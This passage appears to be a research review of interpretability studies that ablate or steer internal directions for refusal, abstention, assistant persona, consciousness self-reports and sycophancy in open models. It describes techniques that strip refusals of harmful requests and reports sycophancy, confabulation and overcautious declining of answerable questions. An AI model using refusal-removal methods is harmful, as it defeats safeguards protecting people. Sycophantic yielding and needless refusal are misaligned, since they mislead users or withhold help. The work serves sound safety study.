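Aaliyan ran the most direct test by ablating the harm-refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and measuring both harm refusal and abstention. In the strongest setting, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%, while abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Ablating the harm direction had little effect on abstention, but ablating the abstention direction had little effect either, although a probe could identify the relevant questions perfectly. Abstention in this model may rely on several copies of the signal, or on a direction that the method did not find. If no single ablation reduces abstention much, its survival after the harm ablation is only weak evidence that the two behaviors have separate mechanisms.

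Itai and colleagues used steering instead of ablation and found that subtracting the harm direction in Qwen3-4B also reduced abstention on questions about invented things. One question was who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model replied that it did not recall such a character. After the harm direction was subtracted, the model named an actress who does not exist.

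The two results are compatible, because steering can push activations further than ablation does. Itai and colleagues subtracted 16 units along the harm direction. Because that direction has a cosine of 0.19 with the missing-knowledge direction, they also subtracted about 3 units along the latter, though this estimate is rough because the two directions come from different layers. A shift of that size could have an effect, since their matched directions had noticeable effects even at small strengths. Ablation removes only the component already present, which may be small when a question is harmless.

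The relationship also depends on how broad the edit is. When Joad and colleagues ablated the mixed direction, this suppressed refusals across categories, including refusals of incomplete requests. None of those categories covers only missing knowledge, but a model that stops declining incomplete requests, for example about a document the user forgot to attach, can only invent the contents.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* also provides indirect evidence from training. Safety training alone made three models decline more general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The share declined rose from 17% to 32% in Llama-3-8B, from 25% to 40% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 42% in Gemma-2-9B. In the Llama model, correct answers fell by 14.6 percentage points and false answers by only 0.6, so nearly all the additional questions it declined were ones it would otherwise have answered correctly. Ablating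 harm refusal might reverse this unnecessary caution, but the study did not test that.

### False answers gained and correct answers recovered

Removing abstention can add more false answers than correct ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model declines 100 questions but knows the answers to 20 of them. If an edit makes it answer all 100, it would give about 20 correct answers and 80 false ones. The number of correct answers could be higher if some guesses are right, particularly on yes-or-no questions, or lower if the model fails to recall some of the answers it knows.

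Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a false answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a false one costs c, the net value is

20 − 80c

This is positive only if c is below 0.25, meaning that a false answer does less than a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. With political refusal, the model might instead know 80 of the 100 answers. Removing the refusal would then be worthwhile for any c below 4, provided the edit did not disrupt the model's recall. It may have disrupted recall in Qwen3-8B, which confabulated under political ablation.

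No one appears to have published this calculation with real data for an ablated abstention direction. Itai and colleagues measured whether the model abstained but not whether its new answers were correct.

The closest measurements are of the opposite change. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* trained three chat models to abstain more and used GPT-5 to classify their answers before and after training. Natural Questions is a collection of questions that people typed into Google.

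| Model | Questions | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 63.1% → 51.6% | 19.8% → 8.7% | 17.2% → 39.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 26.5% → 18.3% | 42.1% → 21.0% | 31.4% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 45.3% → 43.8% | 30.3% → 11.0% | 24.5% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 13.1% → 15.6% | 52.1% → 30.3% | 34.9% → 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 68.2% → 53.3% | 19.6% → 9.2% | 12.2% → 37.5% |
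| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 26.3% → 20.3% | 33.9% → 24.4% | 39.8% → 55.4% |

An edit that exactly undid this training would affect the models very differently. On TriviaQA, Llama would regain about as many correct answers as false ones, Gemma would regain more correct answers than false ones, and Qwen would regain about 1 correct answer for every 13 false ones. These are net changes, so they do not show what happened to individual questions. They also cover only the abstentions that training added. The questions that the models already declined may include a larger share that they cannot answer, in which case removing all abstention would produce more false answers for each correct one.

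Better training makes abstention more selective, so removing it does more harm. When the researchers followed the abstention training with safety training, Gemma's false answers on TriviaQA fell from 19.6% to 8.8%, while its correct answers fell only from 68.2% to 67.5%. Undoing those abstentions would add about 14 false answers for each correct one.

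## Self-identification as an AI and the assistant persona

Claude 3.5 Haiku's abstention seems to depend on its role as an AI assistant. Many other trained behaviors in chat models may too, and if so, one edit to that role could change all of them.

### Four behaviors that can come apart

The assistant role includes at least four behaviors:

- stating that one is an AI
- naming one's developer
- disclaiming feelings, opinions or abilities
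- keeping the assistant's helpful, even-tempered manner

Many models identify themselves as an AI but name the wrong developer. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models did this, most often naming OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that the wrong developer was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, probably because training data contain so much text from or about those companies' models. Researchers do not appear to have isolated a direction for the developer's name. The closest evidence is that Ko's incompletely edited Nemotron model kept its stock sentence naming NVIDIA.

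Whether a model says it is an AI can depend on the kind of text it is writing. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a small OLMo 2 chat model "Are you conscious?" 25 times. It said no in 23 answers, often beginning "As an AI language model". When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with details like a walk by a river. Larger models with more post-training may keep to the assistant role better.

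Šekrst also counted occurrences of the phrase "as an AI language model" in training text. It appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a pretraining collection similar to OLMo 2's, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the post-training example dialogues. This is good evidence that the model learned the phrase mainly from post-training.

### A direction for disclaimers

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight chat models about themselves with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. Removing the template reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 53% to 36% and raised the share claiming feelings or similar experiences from 1% to 15%. Gemma 2 9B, for example, normally replied that it had no feelings. Without the template, it dropped this disclaimer and wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", though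 it still identified itself as an AI ("They call me AI").

In three of the models, Maczan found a disclaimer direction by difference in means and then added or subtracted a multiple of it.

| Model | Disclaimers without steering | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% |

When Maczan added the direction without the template, disclaimers rose at least to the level the template normally produces. The template may therefore work partly by shifting activations along this direction.

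The evidence that disclaimers depend on the direction is weaker. Maczan subtracts the direction, which is additive steering rather than ablation, though Maczan describes it as removing the direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction of the same size lowered disclaimers by 25 points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered them by only 10. A stronger subtraction reduced disclaimers to 5% across the three models, but 15% of the text broke down.

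The experiment also cannot separate the first behavior on the list from the third, because the judge counted both "I'm just a language model" and denials of feelings as disclaimers. It does separate disclaiming feelings from claiming them. If these were opposite ends of one direction, the cosine similarity between their measured directions would be close to −1, but it was between 0.17 and 0.44. Subtracting the disclaimer direction also left claims of feelings mostly unchanged.

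### The assistant axis

Directions can also represent character traits. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues used a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, to automatically generate responses with and without it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can use such a vector to monitor a trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait without retraining.

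A persona vector covers one trait, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction for the assistant character as a whole. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, kept those in which the model played the role, and averaged the activations. They did the same for the models' normal answers and defined the assistant axis as

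v ∝ μ_assistant − μ_roles

where μ_roles is the average over all the roles that a model fully adopted. In the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the main dimension along which the roles differed. The roles also differed in other ways, however, and it took 4 to 19 dimensions to account for 70% of the variation among them.

Lu and colleagues then assigned the models ordinary occupations and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen3-32B playing a debugger still gave its real name and named the company that developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and mentioned neither being an AI nor the company. Gemma tended to invent nonhuman characters instead, and Llama invented both human and nonhuman ones. With stronger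 steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

Human roles such as consultant and reviewer are also near the assistant end of the axis, so the axis represents more than being an AI. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward that end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Post-training seems to add the AI identity to a helpful human character that the base model already represents.

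Models also move along the axis without any intervention. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept them near the assistant end, while emotional problems and discussions of AI consciousness drew them away from it. To limit this movement, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the component along the axis:

h' = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

In the earlier toy example, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), a minimum of 5 changes the activation to (5, 4), while a minimum of 2 leaves it unchanged. Ablation would give (0, 4).

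Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests. The researchers chose the settings using these tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts. In one long conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. The uncapped model encouraged the belief and called the user a pioneer, while the capped model gave more cautious answers.

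### Whether a compliant persona controls refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested whether a persona direction can control refusal of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive, and a refusal direction by contrasting 450 harmful prompts with 450 harmless ones. They added the persona direction at one layer while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. In some conditions, they also ablated it at the same layer or a later one.

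| Intervention | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then ablated at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then ablated two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then ablated four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction ablated two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Adding the persona direction nearly eliminated refusals in Llama and more than halved them in Qwen. Ablating it at the same layer restored the refusals, as expected, because this immediately cancels the addition. Ablating it two layers later is more informative because other parts of the model had already processed the altered activations. This still restored most refusals, while ablating a random direction did not.

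Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona prevents the model from expressing it. They point out that adding the refusal direction at a late layer partly restored refusals, while adding it at an early layer did not. But the early addition seems to have damaged the answers. A safety classifier marked 98% of Llama's answers as unsafe after the early addition, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them. The early-layer result is therefore poor evidence about where the persona acts.

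The direction also may not represent a persona. Several of the evasive instructions told the model to refuse, so the direction may mostly represent willingness to answer. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it opposed refusal slightly but did not simply cancel it. Its cosine similarity with the assistant axis was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so adding it would not have moved the models away from the assistant character.

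The study shows that adding a compliant persona can suppress refusal. It does not show that a model's ordinary refusals depend on its persona, because none of the 11 conditions ablates the persona direction in an otherwise unmodified model.

When a model stopped refusing, it did not always give a harmful answer. With the persona added, 56% of Llama's responses were neither harmful nor detected as refusals. Zhong and Li call these responses degenerate, but they detected refusals by matching phrases, so some may have been refusals worded differently.

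### Refusal ablation and reports about inner states

Ablating harm refusal can change what a model reports about itself. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which they and various other things have minds. The researchers repeated the questions after ablating the refusal direction. In a third condition, they left refusal in place and added a "consciousness vector", found by contrasting answers that claim consciousness with answers that deny it. The last column of this table, calculated from their averages, shows how far ablation moved each rating toward 10.

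| Subject | Original | Refusal ablated | Consciousness vector added | Share of the distance to 10 covered by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | 33% |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 26% |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 22% |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 27% |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 26% |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | 19% |

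Kim and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to deny having minds, and that models then also deny that other nonhuman things have them. Ablation would then remove a trained denial. Alternatively, ablation may make a model agree more readily with whatever a question suggests, in which case the higher ratings would not be evidence of anything specific about how the model represents itself.

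The researchers note that the rating for humans did not change significantly, which seems to support the idea that ablation removed a denial, but that rating was already high. If ablation moved every answer about a quarter of the way toward the top of the scale, the human rating would rise by about 0.75, close to the observed 0.57. The model's rating of itself rose somewhat more than this would predict, but it did not differ significantly from the model's rating of chatbots either before or after ablation.

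*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), an earlier report on the same project, found that only six of the 260 harmful prompts used to find the refusal direction presupposed to any degree that an AI has human qualities. The change in self-reports was therefore a side effect of removing a direction found mostly from requests for help with malicious acts. This result fits either reading.

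Control questions could separate the two readings. The earlier report includes questions that keep the subject but replace the mental quality, such as "To what extent does the average robot have durability?" The researchers used them to check that the relationship between the directions for safety and mind attribution did not just reflect the subjects of the questions. High ratings on similar questions with an obviously low answer, such as whether a television has lungs, would reveal a general tendency to agree. Asking the model whether it lacks consciousness would also help. It should agree less after ablation if ablation removes a denial, but more if ablation creates a tendency to say yes.

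A different problem with the consciousness vector is that it mostly erased the distinctions the models had made before. With it added, they gave technology and humans almost the same rating. Šekrst also objects that the vector comes from contrasting two kinds of self-report. Adding it shows that a self-report depends on an internal tendency to give that report, but not that it depends on the state the report describes.

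*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has a better control because the researchers knew the correct answer. They added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma 3 27B's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. In control trials, they asked the same question without adding a vector.

| Model | Reported a thought when there was one | Reported a thought when there was none |
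|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% |

An indiscriminate tendency to say yes would have raised both rates by similar amounts, so the ablated model's answers must depend on whether the vector is present. But ablation may only have made the model more likely to report a signal it already had, as removing a trained denial would, without improving its ability to detect the vector. Suppose the model answers yes whenever some internal signal exceeds a threshold, and the signal follows equally wide bell curves with and without the vector. Lowering the threshold enough to raise detection from 10.8% to 63.8% would also raise false reports from about 0.1% to 7.3%, close to what the researchers measured.

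Controls with random directions also help show whether an effect is specific to the ablated direction. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examined models' reports about text that someone else had placed at the start of their replies. Ablating the refusal direction nearly closed a gap in how well six models recognized such text. In Qwen3-14B, however, ablating a random direction narrowed the gap by about as much, so the change in that model was not specific to refusal.

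A model's internal state can also change without affecting its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers steered a model into what they call a pain state. The state changed the model's behavior and remained readable from its activations. When asked, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

None of these results shows whether a model is conscious. Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence about an inner state only if "I" refers to the model and the state helps cause the report. A trained denial fails this test, and so does a claim of consciousness produced by training or steering. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which used prompts to elicit such claims, acknowledges that they could be training artifacts or sophisticated simulation.

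### Whether the persona is a single constraint

If the assistant persona were a single constraint, one edit should loosen all of these behaviors together. A model might lose its disclaimers but still identify itself correctly, refuse the same requests and give the same advice. Another might invent a name and a birthplace and start helping with requests it used to refuse. Only the second has taken on another character, but counting only the phrase "as an AI" would not distinguish them, because both have stopped using it.

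Maczan's steered models seem closer to the first case, since they gave fewer disclaimers without claiming more feelings. The measurements cover only how the models described themselves, so their other behavior may also have changed. The models that Lu and colleagues steered away from the assistant end are closer to the second case. They took on new characters with their own names, histories and styles, so several parts of the role can change together.

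Refusal does not always change with the rest of the assistant role. Zhong and Li suppressed refusal with a direction that has little in common with the assistant axis, and found that the refusal direction itself was also nearly perpendicular to that axis. Steering away from the assistant made harmful role-play prompts only slightly more successful, but there was limited room for an increase because these prompts already succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

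Lu and colleagues also assigned Qwen3-32B a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to comply, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Leaving the assistant role removes some restraint, but the model's behavior also depends on the character it adopts.

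## Sycophancy as one direction or several

Sycophancy may be a single trait with its own direction, or several behaviors that an experimenter would have to edit separately.

### Varieties of sycophancy

Three behaviors usually count as sycophancy:

- giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason
- agreeing with whatever opinion the user has stated
- praising work that does not deserve it

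A justified change of mind can look much like the first of these. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, give an example of each. In one, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then changes its answer to "poet" when the user asks if it is sure. In the other, it attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky and corrects this to Max Bruch after the user supplies a reference note. They measure the two behaviors separately:

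yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under unsupported pushback / all initially correct answers

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all initially wrong answers

Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had average yielding rates of 17% to 74% and updating rates of 54% to 64%. When the same evidence was presented as the user's own opinion, updating fell to between 40% and 56%.

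Sycophancy is a hard case for ablation because the model is not withholding an answer, and agreeing is correct when the user is right. An edit that reduced all agreement would improve a sycophancy score but also make the model reject true statements.

In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues showed that a difference-in-means direction could steer sycophancy, but they treated it as one behavior.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

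In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. The user then proposed an answer. If the model repeated a false answer, they counted it as sycophantic agreement, and if it repeated a true one, as genuine agreement. They also added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some replies, whether or not the answer was correct.

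In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2. The model thus seems to represent agreement in general before it distinguishes the two kinds.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction. This table gives the average change in the target behavior, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other behaviors in parentheses.

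| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This is good evidence that steering can change the behaviors separately, but what the directions represent is less clear. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the repeated answer is true, so the difference between their directions may reflect the model's representation of truth rather than of deference to the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

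The main tests also provide little evidence about removing sycophancy. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false answer to these easy questions, so the researchers could only add the sycophantic direction. On harder questions, the model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its replies. Steering on those questions changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviors. But genuine agreement made up only 6.2% of the replies, so it could not have fallen much.

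In another test, the researchers projected out all the directions for one behavior. In the later layers, the directions for the other behaviors could still identify those behaviors. The researchers also report that the removed behavior's own direction could no longer identify it, but this follows almost automatically. If w lies in the removed subspace, then w·h' = 0 for every edited activation h', so w can no longer distinguish anything. The test measures whether directions can identify behaviors from activations, so it does not show whether the model would stop being sycophantic.

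### Three modes that share a direction

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophantic agreement by apparent motive into warmth, seeking approval through flattery, and avoiding conflict. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B a persona for each mode and put it in 948 situations with social pressure. From layer 14 onward, a linear classifier separated the activations for the three modes perfectly, but a language model that read only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time.

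Perfect separation is weak evidence here because a classifier could detect the differences in the persona instructions. Without personas, accuracy was still 96.7%, but the wording of the situations also differed between modes, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

They also added and removed up to eight directions per mode. Adding them to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioral shift for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run had little effect. Every mode scored below 0.07 on a scale where removing random directions scores 0 and erasing the whole layer scores 1.

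Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents each mode redundantly. However, they removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could recover the information from earlier tokens. Erasing a whole layer is also so destructive that even 7% of its effect could be a noticeable change in sycophancy.

The three modes shared a dominant direction and differed in weaker ones. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern for categories of refusal. The shared direction would explain why a single sycophancy vector can affect several modes.

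### How much one direction explains

A direction can be effective for steering even if it accounts for only part of a behavior. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by instructing the model to be sycophantic or not. It used 300 new questions to measure how far steering closed the behavioral gap, which is the difference in judged sycophancy between the two instructions.

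| Intervention | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Direction from the end of the prompt, applied to the prompt | 54.5% |
| Direction from the responses, applied while the model writes | 21.0% |
| Both | 74.9% |

The separate effects add up to 75.5%, almost the same as the combined effect, so the interventions seem to overlap little. The two interventions also used different directions and layers, so the comparison does not show that acting on the prompt is better in general. Both interventions moved the component by twice the difference between the two instructions, which pushes it well past its usual value in a non-sycophantic run.

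The researchers then measured how much of the ordinary difference between the two instructions depends on the response direction. They took the activation h₊ from a sycophantic run and replaced only its component along v with the component from a matched non-sycophantic run, h₋:

h' = h₊ + vvᵀ(h₋ − h₊)

This sets the component to a realistic value, whereas plain ablation sets it to zero. The model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one, measured as the difference in average log-probability per token, was 0.25 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.15 under the other. The last column below is calculated from the published shares.

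| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the instruction's effect removed | Remaining preference |
|---|---|---|
| Response direction only | 29.7% | 0.13 |
| Everything except that direction | 48.5% | 0.06 |
| The whole activation | 80.8% | −0.07 |

29.7% is a large share for one direction among thousands, but on average the model still preferred the sycophantic answer. Refusal in the same model was much more concentrated in one direction. After the researchers disabled the connections that build up the component along the refusal direction, restoring that component alone recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the refusal test reversed an artificial disruption while the sycophancy test examined a difference between instructions.

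### No usable direction in two small models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B respond to pushback. The models answered trivia questions, received one of four scripted objections, and answered again. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, but replaced a wrong answer with the correct one in only 12.5%. For Llama, the rates were 43.1% and 14.0%.

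The researchers wanted to know whether the activations just before the second reply would reveal that the model was about to give in. Their validation protocol had five parts:

1. **Matching.** They contrasted cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question, so that the topic could not explain the difference.
2. **New questions.** They tested each direction only on questions that had played no part in finding it.
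3. **Shuffled labels.** They repeated the procedure with random labels to see what score chance would produce.
4. **Positive control.** They used the same procedure to find a direction for something that is certainly present, namely whether the prompt contains an objection.
5. **Pass mark.** They decided in advance to try ablation only if the score reached 0.70 and clearly exceeded the scores from shuffled labels.

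As in Du and Hu's study, the score measures how well the direction ranks pairs of cases, and guessing would score 0.5. In a pilot with 52 replies from the Qwen model, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to find it and 0.53 on new questions. The results from the full experiment follow.

| Model | Same data | New questions | Threshold from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
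| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Both models failed, so the researchers never ran the ablation. The positive control scored 1.00 on both models. This shows that the procedure can find a strong signal but not that it can find a weak one, because an objection also makes the prompt longer.

The test was also demanding. Every prompt contained an objection, so the direction had to predict which objections would succeed. The models always chose the most probable token, so each question had only one reply per style of objection. The matched cases therefore differed in how the user objected, which added differences unrelated to giving in. Qwen gave in most often to a simple "Are you sure?" and Llama to a user who said the answer was upsetting.

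### Critical personas as an alternative

A vector can reduce sycophancy even if nobody derived it from sycophantic answers. Lu and colleagues published a vector for each of the roles they used to find the assistant axis. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3-32B toward three of these roles: skeptic, judge and devil's advocate. They compared the results with a targeted vector derived from sycophantic and honest answers. In each test question, the user stated a philosophical opinion and the model chose between two options:

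score = log P(option matching the user's opinion) − log P(other option)

On average, the critical roles reduced this score 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. When measured by the models' actual choices, however, the roles came closer to the targeted vector in Gemma than in Qwen. In Gemma, they reduced the share of sycophantic choices by an average of 9.2 points, about the same as the targeted vector's 8.9. In Qwen, they reduced it by 13.0 points, about 62% of the targeted vector's 20.9.

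Any disturbance of that size might produce some of the effect in Qwen. Random vectors reduced its score by 0.76 on average, with large variation, while the roles reduced it by 1.93. Random vectors had much less effect in Gemma.

The role vectors had cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value with the targeted vector, so they are distinct directions from it. A role's name does not reliably indicate its effect. Steering toward a "contrarian" role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from that role.

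### Accuracy when the user is right

The choice of contrast determines whether removing a direction also removes warranted agreement. Let g stand for agreement and s for deference to the user, both of length 1 and perpendicular. Genuine agreement has the activation g, sycophantic agreement has g + s, and disagreement has neither. If half the examples of agreement are sycophantic, contrasting agreement with disagreement gives a direction along g + ½s. Ablating it from genuine agreement leaves

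g − ⅘(g + ½s) = ⅕g − ⅖s

The edit removes four fifths of the signal for genuine agreement. Contrasting sycophantic with genuine agreement isolates the direction for sycophancy, and ablating that direction leaves the one for genuine agreement intact.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used the first contrast to steer Llama-3-8B and tested both sides of each topic. For example, the user claimed once that the Earth is flat and once that it is round. Steering toward disagreement reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides. It also reduced agreement with correct statements on settled facts by 14% to 20%, depending on the calculation.

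Correct agreement was therefore more robust, even though the model had initially agreed with both kinds of statement more than 90% of the time. Buchan could not explain the difference from the activations. The model may have favored true statements by a wider margin, which agreement rates this close to 100% would not reveal.

These results came from prompts that told the model to act like a friend. With neutral wording, it agreed with both sides of an opinion only about 5% of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Steering still reduced its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Steering that is always on can therefore make the model wrongly disagree in conversations where it was not sycophantic.

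Kelkar and colleagues found no such errors in a smaller test. Qwen gave the correct fact for all eight true and eight false claims, whether it was steered toward the skeptic, toward the judge, or with the targeted vector. But with only eight true claims, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 30%.

Ma and colleagues tested whether a model can resist pressure and still respond to evidence. The directions for yielding to pressure and updating on evidence had a cosine of about 0.6, which suggests that an edit to one would affect the other. But they computed each direction by comparing activations after a follow-up message with activations when there was none, so some of the similarity may reflect the extra message. Aamir and Bin Adil found cosines of 0.64 to 0.88 between directions that represented only the presence of different objections.

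Reasoning models carry a similar risk, because an intervention triggered by detecting sycophancy could also interrupt correct reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looked for the places in written reasoning where a model commits to an answer. In one model, sycophantic commitments were 13.5 points easier to detect than correct ones, but in the others they were only 3.1 to 6.3 points easier.

### Steering compared with retraining

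Retraining can also make a model too resistant to the user. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure, yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but updating from a reference note also fell, by 53.7 points. This trade-off did not appear on questions about lesser-known subjects, where the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased updating by 9.6.

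They also trained models on both goals together and, separately, steered them. The table shows percentage-point changes on TruthfulQA, where lower yielding and higher updating are better.

| Model | Yielding, steered | Updating, steered | Yielding, retrained | Updating, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.4 | +4.5 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −4.4 | +1.3 | −21.8 | +14.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −10.3 | +6.2 | −8.1 | +2.1 |
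| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | +1.3 | +17.5 | +6.9 |

Retraining worked much better in the Llama models, steering worked slightly better in Gemma, and retraining made Qwen more likely to yield. The comparison is biased toward steering because its figures come from the best of several settings for each model. Ma and colleagues also removed the overlap between the yielding and updating directions before steering. After this change, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5.

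Other training methods may keep models more open to correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trained models to reason about a user's claim. After answering a question wrongly, these models accepted a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer in 65% to 80% of cases. The paper warns that training models only to be skeptical of users can make them reject true information.

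Directional ablation has not had a comparable test. Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from steering or retraining, and Jain and colleagues' removal test measured changes in the next token's probabilities without checking whether answers were correct. Ablation might do less damage in neutral conversations than steering with a constant push, but if the direction partly represents agreement, ablating it could still make the model less likely to agree with true statements.

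### Whether less sycophancy means stronger refusal

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether making a model less sycophantic also makes it refuse more harmful requests. They trained three Qwen3.5 base models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy direction to the activations. Because the added direction produced part of the behavior, training built less of it into the weights, and the models were less sycophantic once the researchers removed the direction.

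Compared with ordinary training on the same answers, this method reduced sycophancy in the 35-billion-parameter model by 53.5 points but raised refusal of harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal fell by 7.1. Random directions sometimes improved refusal as much as the sycophancy direction did. Refusal did not consistently improve, which is surprising because the examples used to find the direction included compliance with harmful requests.

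The results were better when users expressed praise, trust or disappointment to push the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had reduced refusal of these requests by 8 to 28 points. Selected versions trained with the added direction refused them 14.5 to 26.4 points more often than the ordinarily trained models. Some of these versions came from exploratory changes to the training, so the benefit could be smaller in a new test. The experiment limited how much sycophancy the models learned, which is different from removing sycophancy they already had.

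### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they examine different behaviors. Kelkar and colleagues measured whether models agreed with opinions, while Aamir and Bin Adil measured whether models abandoned correct answers under pushback. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found evidence that models represent sycophancy about facts and about opinions separately, so failing to find a direction for one is weak evidence that the other lacks one.

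Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activations after the model's answer was already in the text, while Aamir and Bin Adil attempted the harder task of predicting the answer beforehand. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, so it is unsurprising that Buchan's steering, which was strongest at layer 8 of Llama, affected both.

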